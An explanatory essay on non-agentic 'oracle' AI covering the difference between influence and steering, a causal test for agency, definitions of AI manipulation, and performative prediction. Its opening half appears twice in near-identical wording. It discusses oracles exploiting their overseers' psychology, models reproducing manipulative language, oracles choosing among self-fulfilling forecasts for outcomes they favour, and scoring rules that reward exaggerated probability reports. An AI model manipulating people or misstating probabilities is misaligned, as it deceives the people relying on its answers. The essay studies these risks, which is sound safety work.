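# Can an AI That Does Not Steer Still Change the World Through Its Outputs?

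## What it means for an AI not to steer

Non-agentic AI is an approach to AI safety in which researchers try to build systems that understand the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals of their own. Its oldest form is the oracle, an AI that only answers questions. A recent form is the Scientist AI of LawZero, the non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded. Proponents of both worry that a very capable system with its own aims might pursue them against people's interests. They hope a system without aims would be just as knowledgeable and much less dangerous, but people would still read its answers and act on them.

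*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson et al., 2026) lists questions that such a system should be able to answer, including whether a drug will effectively treat a lung disease. Suppose a hospital buyer asks this question and the system gives a probability of 70 per cent. She had already decided to buy the drug if the probability was above 60 per cent, so she places the order. Hundreds of patients take the drug, and the maker of a rival treatment loses a contract.

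If the system has no goals, it did not aim at the sale, but we still have to ask whether its answer had an effect and what determined the direction of that effect. In the buyer's case, the answer plainly had an effect. Its direction depended on the evidence about the drug, any errors in that evidence, the buyer's threshold of 60, and her choice to ask about this drug rather than another. The same answer of 70 per cent could lead an investor in the rival company to sell his shares.

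In this report, an output is anything an AI system gives to people, from a probability to a turn in a conversation. An output's influence is any effect it has on what people believe or do, whether or not that effect was intended. A system steers when it chooses outputs because of the outcomes they will cause.

### Prediction and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known pessimists about advanced AI, divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. Prediction is anticipating what one will observe, and steering is bringing about some outcomes in preference to others. They draw this distinction in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

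Prediction has a single standard of success, as the arithmetic of scoring shows. Suppose an AI puts the chance of an event at 80 per cent. If its trainers reward it in proportion to the probability it gave to what then happened, an honest report scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. (The supplement gives 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) A claim of 100 per cent scores 0.8, so this rule trains the AI to overclaim. Scoring the logarithm of the probability fixes this. The honest report then averages about −0.50 and a claim of 95 per cent about −0.64, while a claim of 100 per cent incurs an infinite penalty the first time the event does not happen. In general, if the true chance is p and the AI reports q, the expected score p·log q + (1 − p)·log(1 − q) is highest when q = p. Other rules also reward honesty, but only the logarithm gives the same total whether one treats the colour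 of the sky and the wetness of the ground as one question or two.

Two good predictors with the same information will tend to agree, and more so as they improve. More data and computing power may correct a predictor's mistakes without anyone having to say what the right answers are.

Nothing like this holds for steering. Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Roughly, anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or behaves as if it had a set of probabilities and a utility function, which describes how it trades outcomes off against each other. We can check the probabilities against what happens, but the utility function is a free parameter. Two equally skilled generals may fight on opposite sides of a war, and making one more skilled will not change which side he fights for.

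In the hospital buyer's case, a purely predictive system is scored only on how well it estimates the chance that the drug works, so making the sale does not improve its score. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone can build a highly capable system of this kind, because they think good prediction itself requires planning.

### Three pillars and a causal test

LawZero's researchers cut the subject up differently. For Fornasiere and colleagues, agency rests on three pillars, each a matter of degree.

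- *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display weights, whereas a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and run code.
- *Goal-directedness* is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal. A chess engine has it, since it favours winning over losing. A classifier trained with the logarithmic score above does not. Give one class double weight and the classifier has acquired a preference.
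- *Intelligence* is the efficient acquisition and use of knowledge, through learning, memory and reasoning.

A system is an agent to the extent that it has intelligence, affordances (ways to act on the world) and goal-directedness. LawZero plans to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. It reasons that an intelligent system with goals but no affordances cannot affect the world, and that one with many affordances but no goals has no reason to use them in any particular direction.

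Both halves of that reasoning are weaker than they look when people read the outputs. A scale can only display weights, but those weights still determine what the shopkeeper charges. How much effect a displayed number has depends on the people who read it. Having no reason to push in a particular direction describes an AI's aims, and the effects of its outputs may still all go one way because of the data or the readers.

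*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that an outsider could use to tell whether a system is steering on purpose. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. In its example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and steps left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it intended only 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Stepping right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and stepping left with probability 0.30. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips the wrong way three times out of four, stepping left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that has had time to learn about the new ice will switch. A further check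 makes the mouse's step have no effect on where it lands. Moving the cheese should then no longer change the mouse's habits, which confirms that the mouse had been adapting in order to get the cheese.

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow as well as a purpose-made plug would, but it would not grow if someone widened the pipe. Kenton and colleagues use this lack of adaptation to distinguish incidental influence from goal-directed influence. Their distinction is almost the same as the one between influence and steering.

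Their paper works through a thermostat and a recommender. The same reasoning extends to a thermometer, a chess engine and a chatbot.

A thermometer fails the test completely. If everyone in the house began responding to a low reading by opening windows instead of lighting the fire, the thermometer would still turn temperature into a reading by the same rule, and its manufacturer would have no reason to build it differently. A thermostat is less clear. If the heater were rewired to cool the room, an existing thermostat would keep following the same rule, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is one.

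A chess engine such as Stockfish passes the test for steering, but only within the game. If someone changed what a move does and programmed in the new rule, the engine would choose different moves. It would play exactly as before if losing began to make its human opponents miserable.

For the recommender, the test's result depends on where the model of the user comes from, a question Kenton and colleagues raise. Researchers had proposed training a recommender on *predicted* clicks, computed from such a model, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. If engineers fit the model to past clicks, as is common, then a change in how people's opinions respond to content changes the model, and through it the recommendations. The system is then adapting to the way it influences people, which is the test's criterion. With a user model from another source, the result could be different,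 and the original diagram of the system does not show the model's source.

The test is hardest to apply to a chatbot. If a language model has learned only to imitate human text and is then frozen, its next sentence will be the same even if its readers start doing the opposite of whatever it recommends. By the test, it is not steering them. But if its developers trained it on users' approval, a change in what users approve of would have produced a different chatbot, so training and chatbot together count as an agent. Unlike a thermostat, a chatbot can also be told that its readers now do the opposite of what it recommends, and it may well adjust its advice. Whether a frozen model steers may then depend on what is in the prompt.

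Whether an AI steers also depends on what people connect it to. The online essay *Steering systems* says that a single completion by a language model is probably not a steering system in the real world. It then sketches how to build one from parts that do not steer and could each pass an inspection on their own. One part predicts what the world will look like after an action, another scores the predicted worlds, a third shortlists actions, and a few lines of code search the possibilities for a high score.

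Kenton and colleagues also caution that which variables count as decisions and which as goals depends on the variables the modeller includes. The claim that an AI does not steer is therefore incomplete until one specifies which outcomes it does not steer towards, and whether the claim covers only the model or also the training process and the surrounding software.

### Oracles, and systems that join in

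The proposal to use an AI only for answers is older than any of these tests. *Oracle AI*, a reference page on LessWrong, the online forum where much of the argument took place, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. The definition therefore treats answering as a way of acting. The paper also discusses physical confinement, ways of checking an oracle's accuracy, and the psychological weaknesses through which an oracle might influence the people overseeing it. It cautiously concludes that oracles are probably safer than AIs that can act freely.

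Yudkowsky objected that every oracle would be an agent underneath. He argued that few of the many things an oracle could believe are true, so arriving at the true ones takes a process of selection, which amounts to a goal of having correct beliefs. More computing power would serve that goal, and in the extreme case the oracle would turn everything outside its box into computers, including us. But a thermometer also arrives at one reading out of many possible ones, by responding to the temperature. The causal test distinguishes selecting an answer because it fits the evidence from selecting it for what it will bring about. The disaster Yudkowsky describes requires the second kind of selection. He may be right that the first tends to turn into the second in a very capable system, but that is a claim about how such systems develop, and it does not follow from the meaning of "intelligent".

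Oracles also differ in how much information they give. Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on AI safety, divides them into predictors, question-answerers and advisors, according to LessWrong. A predictor takes in data and produces a probability distribution over future data. A question-answerer also takes in a question. An advisor tells us what we ought to do, and Muehlhauser holds that a safe one would need to fully understand human values.

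Outputs along this range differ in how much the evidence leaves undecided. For a given body of evidence, the buyer's question about the drug has one best answer, which is a number. If she asks for a page of explanation, thousands of different pages would all be true, but they would differ in what comes first, which side effects they mention, and which comparison the reader remembers. This is the practical difference between a system that only understands and one that also participates, meaning that it joins in people's conversation, writing or deliberation. A system might understand persuasion as well as any historian of propaganda and still output only probabilities. Once it drafts the buyer's memo to her board, something besides accuracy has to determine the wording. If the effect on the board doesn't, habits learned from the training text probably will. LawZero's own design includes both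 a component that estimates probabilities and one that writes hypotheses and explanations.

### Why a system that does not steer cannot manipulate

There is still a good argument that not steering is enough, and it starts from what manipulation is. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in language models, contrasts manipulation with persuasion. Persuasion can work through reasons that a person is able to examine, while manipulation exploits weaknesses in how people judge, often without their noticing. A swindler flatters a widow before he mentions the investment because of the effect he expects flattery to have on her. If he had no such expectation, or if it did not guide what he said, there would be no scheme.

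A system that does not steer may well know how people can be influenced, since a good model of the world includes the fact that flattery works. But it never uses that knowledge to choose its answer, so it cannot be trying to influence anyone. This removes the danger that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom saw in an oracle that plays on its keepers' psychology, even if the system becomes more intelligent. For example, understanding the hospital buyer better would not change the 70 per cent figure.

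How much the argument proves depends on the definition. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find four ingredients in the definitions on offer:

- *incentives*: changing people raises the reward that the system gets in training;
- *intent*: one can understand the system as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective;
- *covertness*: people do not know how the system is trying to change them;
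- *harm*: people end up worse off.

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) adopts a definition of manipulation that includes intent, so accidental manipulation does not count. The argument holds under that kind of definition but is harder to defend under others. Carroll and colleagues point out that language models seem to pick up manipulative ways of talking from the internet text they imitate, so a model can reproduce sentences that a swindler chose years ago. They also note that manipulation does not strictly require incentives, since a system with random settings could, by an extraordinary coincidence, produce perfectly manipulative text.

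Lawyers may care even less about what goes on inside the model. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that one can attribute intention to a chatbot based on its designers, the product, the user, or its foreseeable effects. Its example is Replika, a companion app whose maker advertises an actual emotional connection. A court that took this view would not need to find that the model steers, because the company's purpose would be enough. I think this is fair as law, but it shifts the question from what the system does to who is responsible for it.

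## What it means for an AI not to steer

Non-agentic AI is an approach to AI safety in which researchers try to build systems that understand the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals of their own. Its oldest form is the oracle, an AI that only answers questions. A recent one is Scientist AI, from computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero. Researchers working on both worry that a very capable system with its own goals might pursue them against people's interests. They hope a system without goals would be just as knowledgeable and much less dangerous. But people would still read its answers and act on them.

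*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) lists questions that such a system should be able to answer, including whether a drug will effectively treat a lung disease. Suppose a hospital buyer asks this and the system gives a probability of 70 per cent. She had already decided to buy the drug if the figure was above 60, so she places the order. Hundreds of patients take the drug, and the maker of a rival treatment loses a contract.

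The buyer's case raises three separate questions: whether the system aimed at the sale, whether its answer had an effect, and what determined the direction of that effect. Saying that the system has no goals answers only the first. The system aimed at nothing, but its answer did have an effect. The direction of that effect depended on the evidence about the drug, any errors in that evidence, the buyer's threshold of 60, and her choice to ask about this drug and not another.

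Here, an output is anything the system gives to people, from a probability to a turn in a conversation. Its influence is any difference it makes to what people believe or do, whether or not anything aimed at that difference. A system steers when it chooses outputs because of the outcomes they will cause.

### Prediction and steering

The word "steering" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent pessimists about advanced AI. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. Prediction means anticipating what one will observe, and steering means bringing about some outcomes rather than others.

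Prediction has a single standard of success, as the arithmetic of scoring shows. Suppose an AI believes an event has an 80 per cent chance of happening. If its trainers reward it in proportion to the probability it gave to what then happened, an honest report earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. (The supplement prints 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) A flat claim of 100 per cent earns 0.8, so this rule trains the AI to overclaim. Scoring the logarithm of the probability instead fixes this. The honest report then averages about −0.50 and a claim of 95 per cent about −0.64, while a claim of 100 per cent incurs an infinite penalty the first time it fails. If the true chance is p and the AI reports q, the expected score p·log q + (1 − p)·log(1 − q) is highest when q = p. Other rules also reward honesty, but only the logarithm gives the same total whether one treats the colour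 of the sky and the wetness of the ground as one question or two.

Two good predictors with the same information will tend to agree, and they will agree more as they improve. More data and computing power may correct a predictor's mistakes without further guidance.

Skill at steering does not determine which outcomes a system steers toward. Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Roughly, anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or behaves as if it had probabilities and a utility function, which describes how it trades outcomes off against each other. The probabilities can be checked against what happens, but the utility function is a free parameter. For example, two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled, and making one of them more skilled will not change which side he fights for.

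A system that only makes predictions for the hospital buyer is scored on how accurately it estimates the chance that the drug works, and whether the sale happens doesn't affect its score. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone can build a highly capable system of this kind, because they think good prediction itself requires planning.

### Three pillars and a causal test

LawZero's researchers cut the subject up differently. For Fornasiere and colleagues, agency rests on three pillars, each a matter of degree:

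- Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display weights, whereas a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and run code.
- Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal. A chess engine has it, since it favours winning over losing. A classifier trained with the logarithmic score above does not, but give one class double weight and the classifier has acquired a preference.
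- Intelligence is the efficient acquisition and use of knowledge, through learning, memory and reasoning.

A system is an agent to the extent that it has intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. LawZero plans to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. It reasons that an intelligent system with goals but no affordances cannot affect the world, and that one with many affordances but no goals has no reason to use them toward any particular end.

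Limiting an AI to producing outputs is less reassuring once somebody reads them. A scale can only display weights, but the shopkeeper uses them to set the price. How far an output's effects reach depends on the people who read it. Even if the AI has no reason to push in a particular direction, the effects of its outputs may still all go one way because of the data or the readers.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that an outsider could use to tell whether a system is pushing on purpose. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. In its example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and steps left or right, but because of ice it ends up where it meant to go only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so stepping right finds it with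 probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and stepping left with probability 0.30. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips the wrong way three times out of four, stepping left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that has had time to learn about the new ice will switch. A further check cuts the link between the mouse's step and where it lands. Moving the cheese should then no longer change the mouse's habits, which would confirm that the mouse had been adapting to get the cheese.

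A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe as well as a purpose-made plug, but it would not grow if the pipe were widened. Kenton and colleagues use their test to separate such incidental influence from goal-directed influence, a distinction very close to the one between influence and steering.

Their paper works through a thermostat and a recommender, and the same reasoning extends to a thermometer, a chess engine and a chatbot.

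A thermometer clearly fails the test. If everyone in the house responded to a low reading by opening windows instead of lighting the fire, the thermometer would still convert temperature into a reading in the same way, and a manufacturer who knew about this would have no reason to build it differently. A thermostat is a less clear case. If the heater were rewired to cool the room, an existing thermostat would behave as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is one.

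A chess engine such as Stockfish steers, but only within the game. If someone changes what a move does and programs the new rule into the engine, it chooses different moves. But if losing began to make its human opponents miserable, it would play exactly as before.

The verdict on the recommender depends on where its model of the user comes from. Researchers had proposed training the recommender on clicks predicted by such a model, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that if engineers fit the model to past clicks, as is common, then a change in how people's opinions respond to content changes the model, which in turn changes the recommendations. The system is then adapting to the way it influences people, which is what the test is meant to detect. The answer could be different for a user model from another source, and the original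 diagram of the system does not show where the model comes from.

The test takes the most care to apply to a chatbot. If a language model has learned only to imitate human text and is then frozen, its next sentence will be the same even if its readers start doing the opposite of whatever it recommends. By the test, it is not steering them. But if its developers trained it on users' approval, a change in what users approve of would have produced a different chatbot, so training and chatbot together count as an agent. Unlike the thermostat, a chatbot can also be told that its readers now do the opposite of what it recommends, and it may well adjust its advice. Whether a frozen model steers may therefore depend on its prompt.

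Whether a model steers also depends on what people connect it to. The online essay *Steering systems* says that a single language model completion is probably not a steering system in the real world, then sketches how to build one from parts that do not steer. One part predicts what the world will look like after an action, another scores the predicted worlds, a third shortlists actions, and a few lines of code search the possibilities for a high score. Inspecting each part separately could therefore miss that the combined system steers.

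Kenton and colleagues caution that the modeller's choice of variables affects which ones count as decisions and which as goals. The claim "this AI does not steer" is therefore incomplete until we specify which outcomes the AI does not steer towards, and whether the claim covers only the model or also the training process and the surrounding software.

### Oracles, and systems that join in

The proposal to use an AI only for answers is older than this test. LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a reference page on the online forum where much of the argument took place, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) define an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. By this definition, answering is itself a way of acting. They also discuss physical confinement, ways of checking an oracle's accuracy,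 and the psychological weaknesses an oracle might exploit in the people guarding it. They cautiously conclude that oracles are probably safer than unrestricted AIs.

Yudkowsky has objected that every oracle would be an agent underneath. He argues that few of the things an oracle could believe are true, so it must select the true ones, and that this selection amounts to a goal of having correct beliefs. More computing power would serve that goal, so in the extreme case the oracle would turn everything outside its box into computers. But a thermometer also arrives at one of many possible readings, and it does so by responding to the temperature. The causal test distinguishes selecting an answer for its fit with the evidence from selecting it for what it will bring about, and Yudkowsky's disaster requires an oracle that selects for consequences. He may be right that a very capable truth-seeker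 tends to start doing that, but this is a claim about how such systems develop, and it does not follow from the meaning of "intelligent".

Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on AI safety, divides oracles into predictors, question-answerers and advisors, according to LessWrong. A predictor takes in data and produces a probability distribution over future data. A question-answerer also takes in a question. An advisor answers questions about what people ought to do, and would need a full specification of human values to do so safely.

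Outputs along this range differ in how fully the evidence determines them. For a given body of evidence, the buyer's question about the drug has one best answer, which is a number. If she asks for a page of explanation, thousands of different pages would all be true, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one to write. The pages differ in what comes first, which side effects they mention, and which comparison the reader remembers. This is the practical difference between a system that only understands and one that also participates, meaning that it joins in people's conversation, writing or deliberation. A system might understand persuasion as well as any historian of propaganda and still output only probabilities. Once it drafts the buyer's memo to her board, it needs some basis for choosing the wording. If it doesn't choose the wording for its effect on the board, the wording will probably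 come from habits learned from the training text. Even LawZero's design includes a component that writes hypotheses and explanations, alongside the one that estimates probabilities.

### Why a system that does not steer cannot manipulate

Still, there is a good argument, based on what manipulation is, that not steering is enough. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in language models, contrasts manipulation, which exploits weaknesses in how people judge, often without their noticing, with persuasion, which can work through reasons that a person is able to examine. A swindler who flatters a widow before he mentions the investment does so because he predicts what flattery will do to her. If he made no such prediction, or it didn't guide what he said, he would have no scheme.

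A system that does not steer may well know how to influence people, since a good model of the world includes the fact that flattery works. But it never uses that knowledge to choose its answer, so it cannot be manipulating anyone. This removes the danger that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom saw in an oracle that plays on its keepers' psychology, even if the system becomes more intelligent. For example, a deeper understanding of the hospital buyer would not change the 70 per cent figure.

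How much the argument proves depends on how manipulation is defined. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four elements in existing definitions: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive if changing people raises its reward in training, and it has intent if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. Its influence is covert to the degree that people are unaware of how it is trying to change them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) favours a definition that includes intent and so excludes accidental manipulation. The argument holds under that kind of definition.

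Looser definitions complicate the idea of an AI that does not steer. Carroll and colleagues point out that language models seem to pick up manipulative ways of talking from the internet text they imitate. In such a case, the original writer chose the words for their effect, and the model reproduces them. Lawyers may care even less about what happens inside the model. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that one can impute intention to a chatbot from its designers, the product, the user, or its foreseeable effects. Its example is Replika, a companion app whose advertising promises a real emotional connection. This approach may be sound as law, but it addresses who is responsible for the system and leaves open what the system selects for.

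Incentive and intent concern where an influence comes from, and a system that steers neither in training nor in use has neither. People can still be unaware of how its answers influenced them, and they can still end up worse off. Suppose that journals had published the drug's successful trials but not the failed ones. A system that learned faithfully from the journals might answer 70 per cent where the full record supports 50, and the buyer, who cannot see the gap, orders a drug that she would otherwise have turned down. If 70 had been correct, she would also have ordered the drug, and she would have been right to. She asked because she wanted the answer to inform her decision, and designers could remove that influence only by giving her a useless answer.

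## Predictions that change what they predict

The answer of 70 per cent changed what the hospital buyer ordered, but it could not change whether the drug works. Suppose she had instead asked how likely the drug was to become the standard treatment within two years. Doctors, insurers and rival manufacturers would read that answer too. A high figure would encourage orders and a low one would discourage them, so the answer would help determine whether the drug became the standard treatment.

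Researchers call a prediction performative if it changes the probability of the event it predicts. A reaction function f gives the event's probability, f(p), after the system announces a probability p. For the question of whether the drug works, f is flat, because no announcement changes the true probability. For the question about standard treatment, f rises with p. For a forecast of traffic jams, f falls as p rises, because drivers avoid a road they expect to be full. An answer p is self-consistent if it is still correct after people have heard it, so that f(p) = p. Mathematicians call such a p a fixed point of f.

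### From Morgenstern's doubt to a theorem

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible in principle, because a forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome and made the forecast wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) begin their survey, *Performative Prediction*, with his argument.

Twenty years later the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false view of a situation that leads people to behave in ways that make it true. If depositors believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails.

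Merton's definition requires the belief to start out false. A philosophical article, *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, drops that requirement and requires only that the way people used the prediction brought about the outcome. Suppose a teacher hears that a pupil will do well and sets her harder exercises, and she does well as a result. The article counts this as self-fulfilling even if she would have found other motivation and done just as well without the prediction. The reaction function f is flat in that case, because it captures only how much a prediction changes the chance of the outcome.

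In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied to Morgenstern with a study of prices, and Herbert Simon with a study of election forecasts that draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. They showed that a correct public prediction exists whenever f is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the outcome jump.

For a single event, the proof uses h(p) = f(p) − p, the amount by which the resulting probability exceeds the announced one. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, h is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1. If f is continuous, h must therefore equal 0 for some p in that range, and at that point f(p) = p. For more than two possible outcomes, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result.

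The conclusion can fail without continuity. Suppose all drivers avoid a road when an app puts the chance of a jam above 50 per cent, and otherwise take it. If the chance of a jam is 20 per cent when they avoid the road and 80 per cent when they take it, every forecast the app could publish is wrong. One reader with a sharp threshold, such as the hospital buyer with her 60 per cent, can create a similar jump. A crowd of readers with different thresholds smooths it out, so continuity is more plausible for a forecast that thousands of people read than for advice to one person.

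The theorem shows that Morgenstern's problem has a solution in principle. A forecaster would still need to know f to find it, and there may be more than one solution.

### A founder with three correct answers

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, and it will affect how much money arrives and how hard everyone works. Three answers are self-fulfilling, because announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 makes the chance of success equal to the number announced.

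Heitzig writes down an explicit reaction function with these properties:

f(p) = p − (p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(25p/12 + 25/36).

The product is zero at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so those are the self-consistent answers. Suppose the oracle starts with a guess of 0.4, works out what would happen if it announced that guess, and repeats the process with the result. Its guesses go from 0.40 to 0.31 to 0.23 and continue down towards 0.1. If it starts anywhere above 0.8, they settle at 0.9 instead. The guesses stay at 0.8 only if they start exactly there, because the slope of f at 0.8 is about 1.17, so each round enlarges any small deviation. The slopes at 0.1 and 0.9 are about 0.49 and 0.79, so small deviations there shrink.

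Accuracy might determine which answer to give. A common measure is the Brier loss, the squared difference between the announced probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. If the oracle announces p and the true chance is q, the expected loss is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². For a self-consistent answer, q = p, so the expected loss is p(1 − p). The table also includes announcements of 0 and 1, which are not self-consistent.

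| Announced chance of success | Resulting chance of success | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Among the three correct answers, 0.8 scores worst because an event with a chance of 0.8 is harder to predict than one with a chance of 0.9. The other two tie, and they also tie under the logarithmic score, because it too treats success and failure alike. The choice between telling the founder that she will probably fail and telling her that she will probably succeed therefore has to be based on something other than accuracy.

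That something may be as trivial as an engineer's choice of first guess. With a first guess of 0.4, the founder fails nine times out of ten, and with 0.85 she succeeds nine times out of ten. The engineer may not have thought about startups at all. The oracle does not steer, because it never compares the two futures, but its answer still causes most of the difference between them.

Heitzig worries that when several answers would be correct, a capable system might choose the one that leads to outcomes it favours, rather than leave the choice to chance. Rubi and Johannes make a similar point in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* about a trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. Either forecast would come true, because people would buy if it predicted a rise and sell if it predicted a fall. The oracle's designers could ask it to pick whichever forecast is better for humanity, but they would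 then have to specify what is better, which is the problem they had hoped to avoid by building an oracle. This is why some researchers would rather have an oracle report a set of probabilities, or predict a world in which nobody reads its answer.

### Stability, optimality and power

The founder's example concerns one number, but a bank's credit model or a video site's recommender makes millions of predictions from one set of parameters, and people respond to the model as a whole. Juan Perdomo and colleagues extended the idea to such models in 2020, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner set out their definitions.

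Let a model's parameters be θ, and let D(θ) be the distribution of data that appears once that model is in use. Risk(θ, D) is the model's average loss on data from D. In ordinary machine learning D is fixed, but here it depends on θ, which leads to two different notions of a good model.

A model s is *performatively stable* if no other model does better on the data that s itself produces:

Risk(s, D(s)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(s)) for every θ.

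A model o is *performatively optimal* if no other model does better once we let each model produce its own data:

Risk(o, D(o)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) for every θ.

In the founder's case, with the Brier loss, the stable answers are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The optimal answers are 0 and 1, which are both false. (Stable here means only that the data give no reason to change the answer. The founder's 0.8 qualifies, even though repeated revision moves away from any guess beside it.)

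Companies often deal with changing data by retraining their models at intervals. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss function is well behaved and people do not respond too strongly. The exact condition is ε < γ/β, where ε measures how far the data can move when the parameters change, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β measures how quickly the loss's gradient changes with the data. Each round of retraining then reduces the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ times its previous value. For a single probability scored with the Brier loss, the condition is that the slope of f stays between −1 and 1. The founder's f violates this condition around 0.8, so there can be more than one stable answer.

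Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also split a model's loss into two parts. Suppose a company currently uses model φ and is considering θ. Then

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the new model's loss on today's data, and they call reducing it *learning*. The bracket is the change in loss that comes from the data moving, and they call reducing it *steering*. If the founder's oracle changes its announcement from 0.8 to 0.9, its loss falls from 0.16 to 0.09. On today's data, where the chance of success is 0.8, announcing 0.9 would raise the loss slightly, to 0.17. The shift in the founder's prospects then lowers it by 0.08, so the entire improvement is steering in their sense.

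Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use "steering" to mean moving the population to where prediction is easier. Unlike the sense used so far, theirs does not depend on why the system chose its output. An oracle whose prediction went from 0.8 to 0.9 because of a rounding error would get the same reduction in loss, even though it did not choose 0.9 for its effects.

How far can a predictor move people at all? Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, with Meena Jagadeesan, proposed a measure called *performative power*. Take a population of N people and a set of actions open to a firm, such as changes to its algorithm. Let z(u) be person u's data as things stand, and zₐ(u) the same person's data if the firm took action a. Performative power is

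P = the maximum over actions a of (1/N) Σᵤ E[dist(z(u), zₐ(u))],

that is, the largest average change in people that any one of those actions could bring about. (Strictly it is a supremum, in case no single action reaches the maximum.) Suppose a navigation app has 1,000 users and we count a changed route as a distance of 1. If the most disruptive change to its forecasts would send 300 of them a different way, its performative power is 0.3. If a competitor takes half its users, its power over the same 1,000 drivers will probably fall.

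Under suitable assumptions, a firm can improve its accuracy by at most a constant times P by influencing people, so a predictor with little power has little to gain from steering. But P measures how much the firm's actions could affect people, regardless of what the firm or its model is trying to do. A non-agentic oracle that a whole country consults could have far more performative power than one that tries to steer its users but has only a dozen of them.

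### What scoring rules reward

In the table of the founder's answers, announcements of 0 and 1 received the two best scores, even though the resulting chances were 0.05 and 0.95. A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier or logarithmic score, rewards honesty when predictions have no effect on events. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) ask whether such rules still reward honesty when predictions do affect events. They imagine an expert, human or machine, who knows f and reports whatever maximises the expected score.

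They prove that exaggeration is the normal case. For any strictly proper scoring rule and any probability between 0 and 1, there is a reaction function for which that probability is the only self-consistent report, but another report scores better. Under fairly mild conditions, the best report for a randomly drawn smooth reaction function is almost never self-consistent, leaving aside reports of complete certainty.

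The Brier loss shows why. Near the honest answer, a small exaggeration costs almost nothing in accuracy, because the loss is flat at its lowest point. But the exaggeration also pushes the event towards certainty, which makes it easier to predict, and this gain is larger than the cost. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives the balance for the best report p:

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½).

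The left side is the error in the report, and f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function at p. The error is zero only if the slope is zero or the report is one half.

If f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p, the only self-consistent report is 0.6, with an expected loss of 0.24. The best-scoring report is 0.8, which makes the true chance 0.68 and the expected loss 0.232. The expert misstates the probability by 12 percentage points to reduce the expected loss by 0.008.

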